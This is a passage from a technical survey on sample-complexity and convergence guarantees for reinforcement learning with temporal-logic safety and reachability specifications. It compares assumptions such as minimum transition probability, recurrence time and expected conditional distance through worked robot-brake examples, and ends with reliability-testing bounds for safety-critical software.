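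Ashok and colleagues reply that assuming p_min is "a relatively light assumption in many realistic scenarios", because a bound can be known from physics or design. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates. For a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, one can infer a bound from the program text without constructing all the states. These are favourable cases, though. If the program text contains the probabilities, the learner uses samples only because the system is too large to analyse in full.

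Kueffner and colleagues consider p_min a slightly weaker assumption than knowledge of the transition graph, since p_min is a single number and the graph contains information about every state. But they also report the opposite view, that designers often know which transitions exist without being able to bound their probabilities, for example when these are error rates. An engineer may know that a brake can slip, or that a steel pin prevents it from slipping, but would find it hard to justify the claim that if the brake can slip, the probability is at least 1 in 100 per use.

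A better-made brake is harder to test because its failures may be rarer. If a faulty brake might slip only once in a billion uses, p_min can be at most 10⁻⁹, and ruling out a slip with an error probability of 0.001 takes about 6.9 billion trials without a slip. Using the assumption takes the fewest trials when failures are frequent, but an ordinary test would soon find those failures anyway.

The designer could instead choose a very low p_min to be cautious and accept the interval that the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues gives when time runs out. This works fairly well at the doorway. With p_min = 0.000001 and the same 10,000 drives, the lower bound on reaching the dock falls only from 0.874 to 0.866. The upper bound stays at 1 until the robot has waited in the doorway about 22.8 million times, but a designer who wants assurance that the policy is good enough needs only the lower bound.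 On the ramp, the interval is no help because it runs from 0 to 1 until the learner has completed all the required trials. Until then, a brake that has not failed in any trial so far may have a satisfaction probability of either 0 or 1.

### When the assumed value is too large

A p_min that is too small costs only samples, but one that is too large makes the guarantee false. Suppose the learner assumes p_min = 0.01 and accepts any brake that passes 688 trials without a slip. It then believes that a faulty brake has at most a 0.001 chance of passing. The actual chance depends on the brake:

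| Actual slip probability q | Chance of passing 688 trials | Probability of holding forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.93 | 0 |

If the assumed value is only twice the true one, the probability of error is about 30 times what the learner calculates. If it is 100 times the true one, the learner will probably accept a faulty brake and report 99.9 percent confidence that it will hold forever.

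The same mistake can make a learner give up on a task that is certain to succeed. Suppose a robot has to get through a jammed door that opens on one push in 10,000. The robot will almost surely succeed if it keeps pushing. But a learner that assumes p_min = 0.01 will probably see 688 failed pushes, conclude that the door never opens, and give the task a satisfaction probability of 0.

More data can expose the error. If the brake slips about once in 10,000 uses and the learner keeps recording after accepting it, the record will eventually show that p_min cannot be 0.01. But a record with no slips is no evidence that the assumed value was right, because a perfect brake produces the same record whatever p_min is.

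## Assuming a bound on how long things take

A designer who cannot put a lower bound on every transition probability may still know how long things take. In the doorway example, a robot that keeps driving is at the dock or in the corridor after two steps, whether q is 0.1 or one in a billion. Kearns and Singh used a bound on this kind of time scale to learn policies for long-run average reward, and several groups have since developed similar approaches for temporal logic.

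Under a policy that uses only the current state, every run in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states, called its final set, that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Once the learner has combined the environment with an automaton for the formula, the final set alone determines whether the run satisfies the formula. So if all but a fraction ε of runs enter their final sets and visit every state in them within T steps, the learner can stop every run at step T and misjudge at most that fraction.

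Perez and colleagues show how this works when the learner only has to check one policy. The learner runs the policy for T steps, notes which states the run keeps revisiting, and counts a success if revisiting them forever would satisfy the formula. With ε = 0.05, 738 runs estimate the satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. On the ramp, the learner counts a robot that is still holding its brake at step T as safe forever, which only the bound on T justifies.

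To choose a policy, the learner also needs a model of the environment. As in the simulation lemma, small errors in the model have little effect over T steps. With S states, the errors add up to at most ε if every estimated probability is within ε/(ST) of the true one.

### A horizon for the best policy

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) introduced this approach. In its set-up, a run succeeds when it reaches an end component in which the system can satisfy the formula forever. The steady-state horizon, which Fu and Topcu call the ε-state value mixing time, is the smallest T such that, from every starting state, the best policy's chance of succeeding within T steps is within ε of its chance of ever succeeding.

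Their learner treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. It merges all unknown states into one state that counts as a success, and follows the policy that looks best over T steps. That policy either is already near-optimal or has a sizeable chance of reaching an unknown state, where the learner collects new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 3ε of the best. The number of steps is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. A more complicated formula makes planning slower, but requires more samples only if it increases T.

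Fu and Topcu tested the algorithm on an environment with eight states, using T = 15 and 95 percent confidence. For a tolerance of 0.01, it stopped after 274,968 steps, although its policy had been optimal since step 204,468. For a tolerance of 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps with a policy whose probability of success was 0.22, compared with a maximum possible probability of 0.22445.

On the ramp with two brakes, however, this horizon is 0 for every q, because the best policy holds the perfect brake and the robot is in a permanently safe end component from the start. A bound on the horizon therefore gives the learner no information about the faulty brake. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the learned model has the same transition graph as the true environment. Fu and Topcu argue that the learner will have found the graph by the time it knows every state. But their test for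 a known state relies on the estimated variance of each transition, which is zero for a brake that has held on every trial so far. Perez and colleagues accordingly describe the algorithm as requiring the graph in advance.

### Recurrence time

Perez and colleagues drop that requirement by putting a time limit on bad policies as well as good ones. The ε-recurrence time of a policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T visits every state of some final set twice. The ε-recurrence time of an environment is the largest ε-recurrence time of any policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

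A robot that always sets the faulty brake has only one final set, the ground below the ramp. It gets there within T steps with probability 1 − (1 − q)^T, so the recurrence time is about ln(1/ε)/q. For q = 0.0001 and ε = 0.05, that is about 30,000 steps. Conversely, a bound of 30,000 steps on the recurrence time implies that each brake either never slips or slips with probability at least about 0.0001 per step. After about 30,000 trials without a slip, a learner given this bound can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the brake never slips.

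The general algorithm explores in much the same way as the one by Fu and Topcu. It samples each pair of state and action

k = ln(2SA/δ) · S²T² / (2ε²)

times before treating it as known, and returns a policy within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner does not need the graph, because any slip frequent enough to fit the recurrence time is too frequent for such an accurate estimate to miss. Until it finishes, it follows policies that are more than 9ε worse than the best for at most about S³AT³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

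These numbers are very conservative. For the two brakes, with T = 30,000 and ε and δ at 0.05, k is about 3.7 trillion, and the policy is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 of the best. In a small grid world with 12 combined states and a recurrence time of 19, the implementation took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, far smaller values of k usually worked.

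### Expected conditional distance

When the task is to reach a target, a bound on how long success takes is enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) introduced the expected conditional distance, which is roughly the expected time to reach the target given that the run reaches it. The formal definition averages over all runs and counts a run that misses the target as 0. The doorway robot reaches the dock in two steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never arrives, so its distance is 1.8 by this definition, or 2 if averaged only over successful runs. Its ordinary expected arrival time would therefore be infinite. An environment's distance is the smallest distance of any optimal policy.

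Markov's inequality turns this average into a horizon. Let D be the step at which a run first reaches the target, or 0 if it never does, and suppose the average of D is L. Runs that arrive after step H contribute more than H each, so

L ≥ H · P(D > H), and therefore P(D > H) ≤ L/H.

If H = L/ε, the right-hand side is ε, so cutting every run off at step L/ε lowers the probability of reaching the target by at most ε.

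Suppose L is 50 and ε is 0.05, so that H is 1,000. The inequality is tight if 95 percent of runs start at the target and the other 5 percent arrive at step 1,000, because a slightly earlier cut-off would miss all the late arrivals. Most tasks are less extreme. If the robot has a 2 percent chance of arriving at each step, the average is also 50, but 95 percent of runs arrive within 149 steps. The learner still has to use 1,000 because it is given only the average.

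The algorithm of Svoboda and colleagues takes a distance ℓ as input and works in two stages:

1. It explores every state that some policy could reach within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/(7S), according to the model so far. It ignores the remaining states, since a policy that needed them to succeed would have a distance above ℓ.
2. It plans over 4ℓ/ε steps in the learned model, keeping track of the average arrival time as well as the probability of success.

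The expected number of samples is of order S⁶Aℓ³/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but with four states, two actions, ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.05, it is about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ before constant factors.

A learner that can only reset and step cannot avoid some dependence on ℓ. Svoboda and colleagues describe an environment in which the system takes about ℓ steps to reach a choice between two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a trap. Until it reaches that choice, the learner can only guess which action is which. Knowing the possible transitions between states does not help unless the learner also knows where each action leads.

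Svoboda and colleagues emphasise that ℓ is an external parameter, which the user can choose without knowing anything about the environment. The learner then competes only with policies whose distance is at most ℓ. For example, the jammed door from before opens on one push in 10,000. A robot that pushes forever gets through almost surely, but its distance is 10,000. If the user sets ℓ to 100, the best policy allowed gives up after about 1,485 pushes and gets through with probability 0.14. The guarantee still holds, but it is now very weak. To conclude that the learned policy is close to the best of all policies, the user still has to know that ℓ is at least the environment's true distance, which is an assumption about the environment.

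They leave safety specifications to future work. G g requires staying safe forever, so there is no time at which it is achieved, and the distance does not apply to it directly.

### Two players

*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the setting to games in which two players take turns on a finite set of states. One player tries to reach a target and the other tries to keep the system away from it forever, so the second player in effect has an always specification, which is a form of safety.

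The distance is harder to define for a game. In one of their examples, the first player can gamble at once and reach the target with probability 0.9, or pass the move to the second player. The second player can then gamble, in which case the first player wins with probability 0.8, or stall, which gives the first player a 0.001 chance of winning at each step. If the second player stalls forever, the first player almost surely wins, so in the endless game the second player should gamble. But over 100 steps of stalling, the first player's chance of winning is only about 0.09, so with any horizon that short the second player would wrongly choose to stall. Five simpler definitions of the distance give 1 or 2 here, because each lets one of the players choose a quick ending.

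Asadi and colleagues instead find the fastest of the first player's best replies to each strategy of the second player. The distance L is the longest time any of these replies takes, which is 1,001 in the example. By Markov's inequality, a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε then changes the value of the game by at most ε/2. For L = 1,001 and ε = 0.05, this horizon is 40,080 steps.

The two learners train together but share neither data nor an algorithm, and each sees only the states where it has to move. In earlier methods, such as that of Ashok and colleagues, one algorithm learned for both players from shared information. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of samples is of order S³AL⁷/ε¹⁰, which exceeds 10³⁶ even for the four-state example.

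The two brakes fit this framework if the robot is the second player and the target is the ground. If the robot must always choose the same brake, the distance is 1/q. But the definition also allows strategies with memory, so a robot could hold the perfect brake for a million steps before switching to the faulty one. The distance is then infinite, although Asadi and colleagues state that it is always finite. Restricting the definition to fixed choices would avoid this, but their proof applies the bound to every strategy, so the proof would need a new argument.

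### Transient time and recurrence under a constraint

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives the sharpest sample bounds. A recurrence objective requires the system to visit some set of states infinitely often, like G F up for the pendulum. In the constrained version, the learner maximises the probability of meeting one recurrence objective while keeping the probability of meeting a second above a threshold. For example, a robot might maximise its chance of servicing several locations forever while keeping at least a 95 percent chance of always returning to its charger. The constraint can also be a safety requirement, provided that the system can never leave an unsafe state once it enters one.

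Such constraints can force the robot to randomise, and the timing of its random choices can determine whether it satisfies them. Suppose that leaving the bench takes the robot to the dock or the corridor with equal probability, and it must avoid the corridor with probability 0.9. Under the best policy, the robot tosses a biased coin once, leaving with probability 0.2 and otherwise staying forever. If it tossed the coin again at each step, it would almost surely leave eventually, and would enter the corridor with probability 0.5.

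Their time scale is the transient time B, the longest expected time before a run enters its final set, over all starting states and all policies that make a fixed choice in each state. With a generative model, B/ε² samples of each state-action pair are enough both for reaching a target and for always avoiding unsafe states, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that this is nearly optimal. For the two brakes, B is 1/q, so with q = 0.0001 and ε = 0.05, B/ε² is 4 million, compared with the 3.7 trillion from recurrence time.

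For recurrence, Wagner and colleagues prove that B is not enough. Suppose a robot paces in front of a sticky door and gets through with probability β at each step. On the other side is a dock from which it always comes back. The robot visits the dock infinitely often if β is positive and never if β is 0. In both cases it is in its final set from the start, so the transient time is 0 whether or not β is positive. The learner therefore also needs a lower bound p on the nonzero probabilities of transitions inside end components, and the sample bound becomes 1/p + B/ε². This p can be much larger than p_min because it does not cover transitions that lead out of an end component. The bound B is enough for those, since a run that kept trying a very rare exit would take longer than B to leave.

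### Which environments each bound excludes

The table gives each parameter's value for ε = 0.05 when one brake is perfect and the other slips with probability q. In the last column, both brakes are perfect.

| Parameter | q = 0.01 | q = 0.0001 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state horizon of the best policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-recurrence time | about 300 | about 30,000 | 1 |
| Expected conditional distance to the ground, with a fixed choice of brake | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
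| Transient time B | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1/p_min | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

Every parameter except the steady-state horizon grows without limit as q approaches 0, but is close to zero when q equals 0. A bound on any of these parameters therefore allows a perfect brake and a fairly bad one, but excludes every brake in between. The impossibility proofs rely on the excluded brakes.

With the two levers, the best policy also takes a long time to succeed. The robot needs 1/q pulls on average to land on the ledge, so its expected conditional distance is 1/q. The steady-state horizon grows too, to about 3,000 steps for q = 0.001. Assuming that good policies succeed soon is therefore enough for a task that requires waiting for a lucky transition, but keeping a system safe by holding a brake requires the assumption that bad policies fail soon.

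### Compared with a minimum probability

A bound on time is the weaker assumption, since one can always derive it from p_min. Perez and colleagues prove that the ε-recurrence time is at most

2S · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^S).

The derived bound is usually far too large, because it allows for long chains of rare transitions. For four states, p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it is about 3 billion steps, whereas the doorway robot needs three steps. A designer who knows the time scale directly should therefore use that instead of the derived bound.

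The converse fails, because a rare event that gets only one chance to happen does not lengthen the transient time. If the doorway robot's wheel catches once in a billion drives, p_min is at most 10⁻⁹, and ruling out an unseen transition that rare takes about 3 billion trials. The transient time is still 2, so B/ε² is only 800 for ε = 0.05. Ignoring the one-in-a-billion risk is safe because the robot takes it only once. However, setting B to 2 also means ruling out a dock that the robot slips out of once in 10,000 steps, since that would make B at least 10,000.

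When a risk recurs at every step, the two kinds of assumption are almost equivalent. For example, assuming that a faulty brake fails within 10,000 steps on average is the same as assuming that it slips with probability at least 0.0001 at each step.

Palasamudram and colleagues question whether one can know p_min, mixing times or expected distances, but this seems too pessimistic about the time that success takes. A designer can often say how long a delivery should take, or set a deadline. With the expected conditional distance, a deadline that is too short only leads to a less ambitious policy. The time that failure takes is much harder to bound because a better brake makes any given bound less likely to hold, as it does with p_min.

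If the assumed time is too short, the learner can be badly wrong about safety. Suppose it assumes a recurrence time of 300 steps and checks a policy that always sets a brake with q = 0.0001. About 97 percent of the runs will still be on the ramp at step 300, so the learner will estimate a satisfaction probability of 0.97 when the true value is 0.

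## Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A learner that is given neither p_min nor a time scale can still aim to be right from some point on, without knowing when that point comes. Alur and colleagues call this convergence in the limit. The learner outputs a policy after every sample, and with probability one the satisfaction probabilities of these policies approach the best possible value. The definition does not bound how long this takes, and the time may be far longer in one environment than in another.

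### A learner that changes its mind at most once

On the ramp with two brakes, a simple rule converges. The learner keeps testing brake 1, resetting the robot after every fall. It recommends brake 1 until that brake first slips, and brake 2 forever after.

If brake 1 is perfect, this recommendation is correct from the start. If brake 1 is faulty and brake 2 is perfect, the recommendation is wrong for 1/q trials on average and correct after that. If both brakes are faulty, every policy scores 0, so any recommendation is optimal. The learner therefore changes its recommendation at most once, and with probability one the recommendation is eventually correct.

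However, it may never be able to confirm that it is right, because only a slip would settle the question, and brake 1 never slips if it is perfect.

The rule extends to any finite environment. The learner keeps trying every action in every state it can reach, and treats each transition as impossible until that transition is observed. Once the learner has tried each action, a newly observed transition can only shrink the core of states it classifies as permanently safe. It therefore revises this core at most once per state-action pair, or at most eight times for the doorway robot.

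With probability one, this learner eventually learns the whole transition graph, and by Chatterjee's theorem the satisfaction probability it calculates for each policy then converges to its true value. Only finitely many policies make a fixed choice in each combined state of the environment and the formula's automaton, and at least one of these is optimal. So once the errors in the calculated probabilities are below half the difference between the highest true probability and the next highest, the learner outputs only optimal policies.

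This argument seems to settle whether any learner converges in the limit for all of LTL, which Alur and colleagues listed as an open question in 2021. Most researchers instead approached the question by looking for rewards that a standard learner could maximise.

### Rewards with a critical parameter

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, combined the environment with a Rabin automaton for the formula. They gave a positive reward in automaton states that should recur forever and a penalty in those that should not. Their theorem states that if some policy satisfies the formula almost surely, maximising the reward produces such a policy when the discount factor and penalty are large enough. It gives no way to calculate how large either must be, and it does not cover tasks where the best satisfaction probability is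 below 1. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also report that the method can miss a policy that succeeds almost surely, for example when the automaton has several pairs of good and bad states.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Rabin automaton with one that accepts a run if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Each visit to an accepting state ends the run successfully with probability 1 − λ. A run that keeps returning to accepting states almost surely ends this way, and if λ is close to 1, a run that makes only a few visits probably does not. For λ above some critical value, a policy that maximises the probability of ending successfully also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

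For G g, every safe state is accepting, so this is the randomly expiring demand of Littman and colleagues with λ in place of μ. The critical value is easy to calculate for the robot at the gap, if its alternative to crossing is a brake with slip probability q instead of the wedge. Crossing is right for every positive q, since it scores 0.99 and holding the brake scores 0. But for small q, a learner that maximises the chance of a successful ending crosses only if λ is above about

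1 − 99q.

With q = 0.0001, λ has to exceed 0.9901, and with q = 0.000001, it has to exceed 0.999901. Alur and colleagues note that users simply set λ to a large default value. With λ = 0.99999, the learner still chooses the brake over the gap if the brake slips less often than about once in ten million steps. For any fixed λ, there is a q small enough to cause this mistake, and the learner is not given q.

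Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. In accepting states the learner receives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. In all other states it receives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1, so a long wait between visits to accepting states barely reduces the value. As both factors approach 1 at suitable rates, the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference between two policies' satisfaction probabilities. Once every value is less than d/2 from its limit, the policy with the highest value must also have the highest satisfaction probability. The learner cannot calculate how close to 1 the discount factors must be for this to hold, because d and the speed of convergence both depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

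In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999, which produced sensible policies for a robot on a grid of 20 cells. For G g, however, γ_B applies at every safe step, so a learner with γ_B = 0.99 would choose the brake over the gap if the brake slipped less often than about once in 9,900 steps.

Setting the discount factor to exactly 1 does not help Q-learning, the algorithm they use. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and adjusts the estimate after each step. Without discounting, the estimates for an end component can stay at the wrong value because each is updated from the others, as happened with the upper bounds for the doorway. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers environments without end components, where this cannot happen.

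### Average reward

Long-run average reward avoids the critical parameter. For G g, Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 for every step until the first violation and 0 afterwards, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. They also prove that this approach fails for G F up if the reward machine's only input is whether the pendulum is up. Any such machine can give a lower average to a pendulum that comes up rarely than to one that comes up often, although both satisfy the formula.

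*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) solved the problem with a reward machine that also records every transition seen so far. The machine uses these transitions to determine which end components satisfy the formula, and for each state in them it designates one action that keeps the run in such a component. The learner receives a reward of 1 per step while it follows the designated actions. If it deviates, the reward stops until a new transition is observed. The actions must be fixed because an end component for G F up may also contain a loop in which the pendulum stays down forever, and the learner should not be rewarded for following that loop.

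A policy that maximises the average reward from this machine also maximises the satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are. But the machine is very large because it needs a separate memory state for every possible set of observed transitions. The doorway robot has four states and two actions, which gives 32 conceivable transitions and more than four billion such sets, even before counting the automaton's states. If the learner knows the transition graph, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough.

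Average reward has no PAC guarantee either, so Le and colleagues use a series of discounted problems. In round k they run a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². They prove that, with probability one, the resulting policies are all optimal from some round on.

On the ramp with one perfect brake and q = 0.0001, the tolerance is small enough to exclude the faulty brake from round 22 on. With q = 0.000001, it is not small enough until round 101, when Zurek and Chen's bound requires roughly 200 trillion samples of each state-action pair.

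The central lemma needs a small correction because, as Le and colleagues word it, it also covers policies that choose at random, and it fails for those. If a policy used the faulty brake with a tiny probability at each step, and that probability shrank from round to round, it could meet every tolerance and still satisfy the specification with probability 0 in every round. The result stands if the PAC algorithm outputs only policies with fixed choices, as such algorithms usually do.

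### Guessing p_min in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues object that discount factors have little to do with the structure of the environment, so the rounds of Le and colleagues reveal little about when optimal policies appear. Their own algorithm, for the task of reaching a target, guesses p_min instead. Stage k works as follows:

1. The learner sets its guess p_k, its tolerance ε_k and its failure probability δ_k all to 1/2^k.
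2. It simulates N_k runs and adds the observed transitions to its counts from earlier stages. At each step it takes a random action with probability μ, and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage.
3. It collapses each apparent end component once it has tried the actions inside often enough to rule out an exit with probability p_k or more.
4. It computes upper and lower bounds on the values, as Ashok and colleagues do, and outputs the policy that looks best. It computes the bounds afresh in each stage, so that errors in old bounds do not carry over.

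The early guesses p_k may be too large, and the policies from those stages have no guarantee. But p_k halves at every stage, so it eventually falls to p_min or below. If p_min is 0.0001, this happens at stage 14, where p_k is about 0.00006. From then on, the PAC guarantee's assumption holds, and each stage outputs a policy within ε_k of the best with probability at least 1 − δ_k.

The proof next shows that the near-optimal policies are eventually optimal. The algorithm outputs only policies that make a fixed choice in each state. There are finitely many of these, so there is a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once ε_k is smaller than this gap, any such policy whose value is within ε_k of the best must be optimal.

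For the doorway robot, a policy reaches the dock with probability 0.9 or 0, so the gap is 0.9. Since p_min is 0.1, both conditions hold from stage 4. If a second route reached the dock with probability 0.899, the gap would be 0.001 and the guarantee of optimality would start at stage 10, which is longer than a user who would accept either route needs to wait.

Palasamudram and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap when all probabilities are fractions. For each state-action pair, take the smallest common denominator of its transition probabilities, and let D be the largest of these. The gap is then at least

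(2D)^(−2SA) · 2^(−2S).

For the doorway robot, D is 10 and the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, which guarantees optimality only from stage 78 onward. The bound uses D because p_min does not determine the gap. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.500001, p_min is close to 0.5, but the gap between them is 10⁻⁶.

### Why only finitely many stages fail

Each late stage can still fail with probability up to 1/2^k, and there are infinitely many stages. Let K be the first stage at which both conditions hold. The expected number of failures from stage K on is at most

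1/2^K + 1/2^(K+1) + 1/2^(K+2) + … = 2/2^K.

The earlier stages add at most K − 1 failures, so the expected number of failures is finite. If infinitely many stages failed with positive probability, that expectation would be infinite. Therefore, with probability one, only finitely many stages fail, and every policy after the last failure is optimal.

This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma. It does not require the stages to be independent, so it applies even though they share data, but the failure probabilities must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If stage k failed with probability 1/k, independently of the others, the sum would grow without limit and failures would recur forever. The probabilities 1/k² that Le and colleagues use add up to about 1.64, so the same argument works for their rounds. They had already proved that all policies are eventually optimal, although Palasamudram and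 colleagues credit them only with convergence in value. The 2026 proof adds a description of the decisive stage in terms of p_min and the gap.

The number of runs, N_k, is a practical weakness. The proof derives it from a horizon within which most runs in the true environment are decided, but the learner is not given that horizon. For the doorway robot at stage 4, the formula requires about 20 billion samples of each transition if the learner is given that two steps are enough. If it has to compute a safe horizon from p_k and the number of states, that number has more than two million digits. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k astronomically large and use a far smaller one in their program. The program also stops when its bounds no longer improve by more than a set threshold, so the theorem does not apply to it, because the theorem is about a learner that runs forever.

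The large N_k is needed to give an explicit failure probability in each late stage, but not for convergence. By the earlier argument, a learner that never stops trying every action converges on any schedule.

### Why the learner cannot recognise the decisive stage

The learner never uses K, which appears only in the proof. Nor can it infer K from results such as a policy that has stayed the same for many stages or bounds that have become narrow, because these also appear before stage K.

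Suppose a brake slips with q = 0.0001, and that at stage k the learner accepts it after enough clean trials to rule out any slip probability of 1/2^k or more, with an error of 1/2^k. The table compares this nominal error with the actual chance that the faulty brake passes:

| Stage | Clean trials required | Nominal error | Actual chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,417 | 0.004 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 7,095 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
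| 12 | 34,066 | 0.0002 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 73,813 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 14 | 158,987 | 0.00006 | 0.0000001 |

The nominal error is correct only from stage 14. At stage 10, the learner has probably given the same answer in every stage, and its stated confidence is 99.9 percent, but there is about an even chance that it has not yet observed the slip. If q were one in a million, the nominal error would be reliable only from stage 20.

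A better test could not solve this, because a learner that could announce when it had reached stage K could use that as a rule for stopping. The lever environments showed that any learner that is sure to stop eventually, even when nothing ever moves, fails with probability at least 0.49 in some environment.

### From reaching a target to staying safe

Palasamudram and colleagues prove their theorem for reaching a target and state that any such algorithm immediately gives one for all of LTL. For always specifications, this skips a step. Their learner is given the target states, but for G g the target would be the core of permanently safe states, which depends on slips that may not have occurred during learning. If the learner models a faulty brake as perfect, it includes the ramp in the core and treats the target as already reached. The construction of Hahn and colleagues provides a target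 that the learner can recognise, but it brings back the critical λ.

The learner can easily supply the missing step by recomputing the core at each stage from the transitions it has seen, using the same test for unseen ones. Once p_k is at or below p_min, the probability that this test fails halves at each stage, so the Borel–Cantelli argument applies here too. Alternatively, since the learner can recognise the unsafe states, it can treat them as the target and minimise the probability of reaching them. On the ramp, either version means testing a brake for longer and longer and rejecting it after a slip, much like the rule that changes its decision once.

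### What a deployer gains

Convergence does not guarantee anything about the policy a deployer has on a particular day. After any number of trials on the ramp, there is some value of q for which the learner still recommends the faulty brake with probability 0.99. A company that has to release its robot after a year of testing therefore has no better worst-case guarantee than it had at the start.

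Convergence is still a reasonable minimum requirement for a learning method. It prevents a learner from preferring the brake to the gap forever, which can happen with a fixed λ even when data is unlimited.

The stages also give a guarantee after finitely many steps, which is more useful than the limit theorem alone. If the learner completes stage 20 with the full number of samples, its policy is near-optimal with high probability in every environment where p_min is at least about one in a million. The deployer does not have to choose p_min before learning starts, and can instead ask the engineers afterwards whether one in a million is a credible lower bound, then run more stages if they doubt it. Palasamudram and colleagues suggest that the same method would work with guesses at a mixing time or an expected conditional distance, which might be easier for engineers to judge.

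Convergence is also more useful if the learner can keep learning after deployment and failures do little harm. The owner of a thousand warehouse robots can carry a stray robot back and update the policy of all the others, and with probability one only finitely many updates will be bad. But if the first failure destroys the only robot, there is no robot left to run a corrected policy.

Regret-free guarantees are weaker than convergence guarantees in one respect, since they allow infinitely many non-optimal policies. But Majumdar and colleagues, who assume p_min, can bound the average loss after a given number of episodes, and convergence guarantees give no such bound.

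Regret also measures the episodes the learner runs, whereas the staged algorithm's guarantee covers only the policies it outputs. While learning, the algorithm takes random actions with the same probability μ at every stage. A robot that learned this way on a real ramp would keep trying the faulty brake, so its behaviour during learning would always have a satisfaction probability of 0. Its regret would grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even after every policy it recommended was optimal.

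## Accepting a stated risk of violation

A company with a fixed release date can ask how often the brake might slip, which is easier to answer than whether the brake is perfect. Any number of trials gives some answer, and the company needs neither p_min nor a time scale to interpret it.

### The three-over-N bound

Suppose a brake completes N trials without a slip. As before, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)^N, which falls as q rises. It reaches 5 percent when

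q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For large N this is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. The tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that q is below 3/N, which is 0.003 after 1,000 clean trials and 0.000003 after a million.

The 95 percent describes the method. If the true q is above the bound, the brake had less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean record, so a tester who follows this rule will make a false claim at most one time in twenty, whatever q is. To give a probability that this particular brake is below the bound, the tester would need a prior. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent only increases the 3 to 6.9. At 95 percent confidence, one slip in the N trials raises the 3 to about 4.7.

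The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that the brake slips as often in use as in testing.

### From one step to a whole mission

Now suppose the robot has to stay safe for H steps. If q is exactly at the bound, it does so with probability

(1 − q)^H = 0.05^(H/N).

This is the lowest probability the tester can guarantee, and it depends only on the ratio of H to N:

| Length of mission | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
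|---|---|
| N/1,000 steps | 0.997 |
| N/100 steps | 0.970 |
| N/10 steps | 0.741 |
| N steps | 0.05 |
| 10N steps | about 10⁻¹³ |
| Forever | 0 |

A guarantee of 0.95 requires about 58 missions' worth of clean trials, close to the 60 lifetimes needed to choose between the two brakes. A guarantee of 0.999 requires about 3,000. When the mission is much longer than the test, the guarantee is close to 0, and for G g it is 0 however long the clean record is.

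The tester could also count each mission as one trial. After 59 missions without a violation, the tester can conclude, again with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a safe mission is at least 0.95. This takes about as many steps, and it still works if q changes during a mission, for example because the brake heats up.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) prefer a Bayesian calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their prior expresses a kind of ignorance about the failure rate and gives almost the same result as Laplace's even prior. After any period without a failure, their calculation gives the system an even chance of surviving another period of the same length, where the table gives 0.05. The Bayesian figure is higher because it averages over the possible failure rates, while the table takes the worst case that fits the record reasonably well.

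### Failure rates too low to test

Reliability engineers ran into this limit in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over control of aircraft. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years.

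Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated what testing to this standard would involve in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software does not wear out, and its answer to a given input is either right or wrong. But inputs arrive at random, so failures do too, and the formula for the brake applies with inputs in place of steps. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight, the failure probability per input, q, can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

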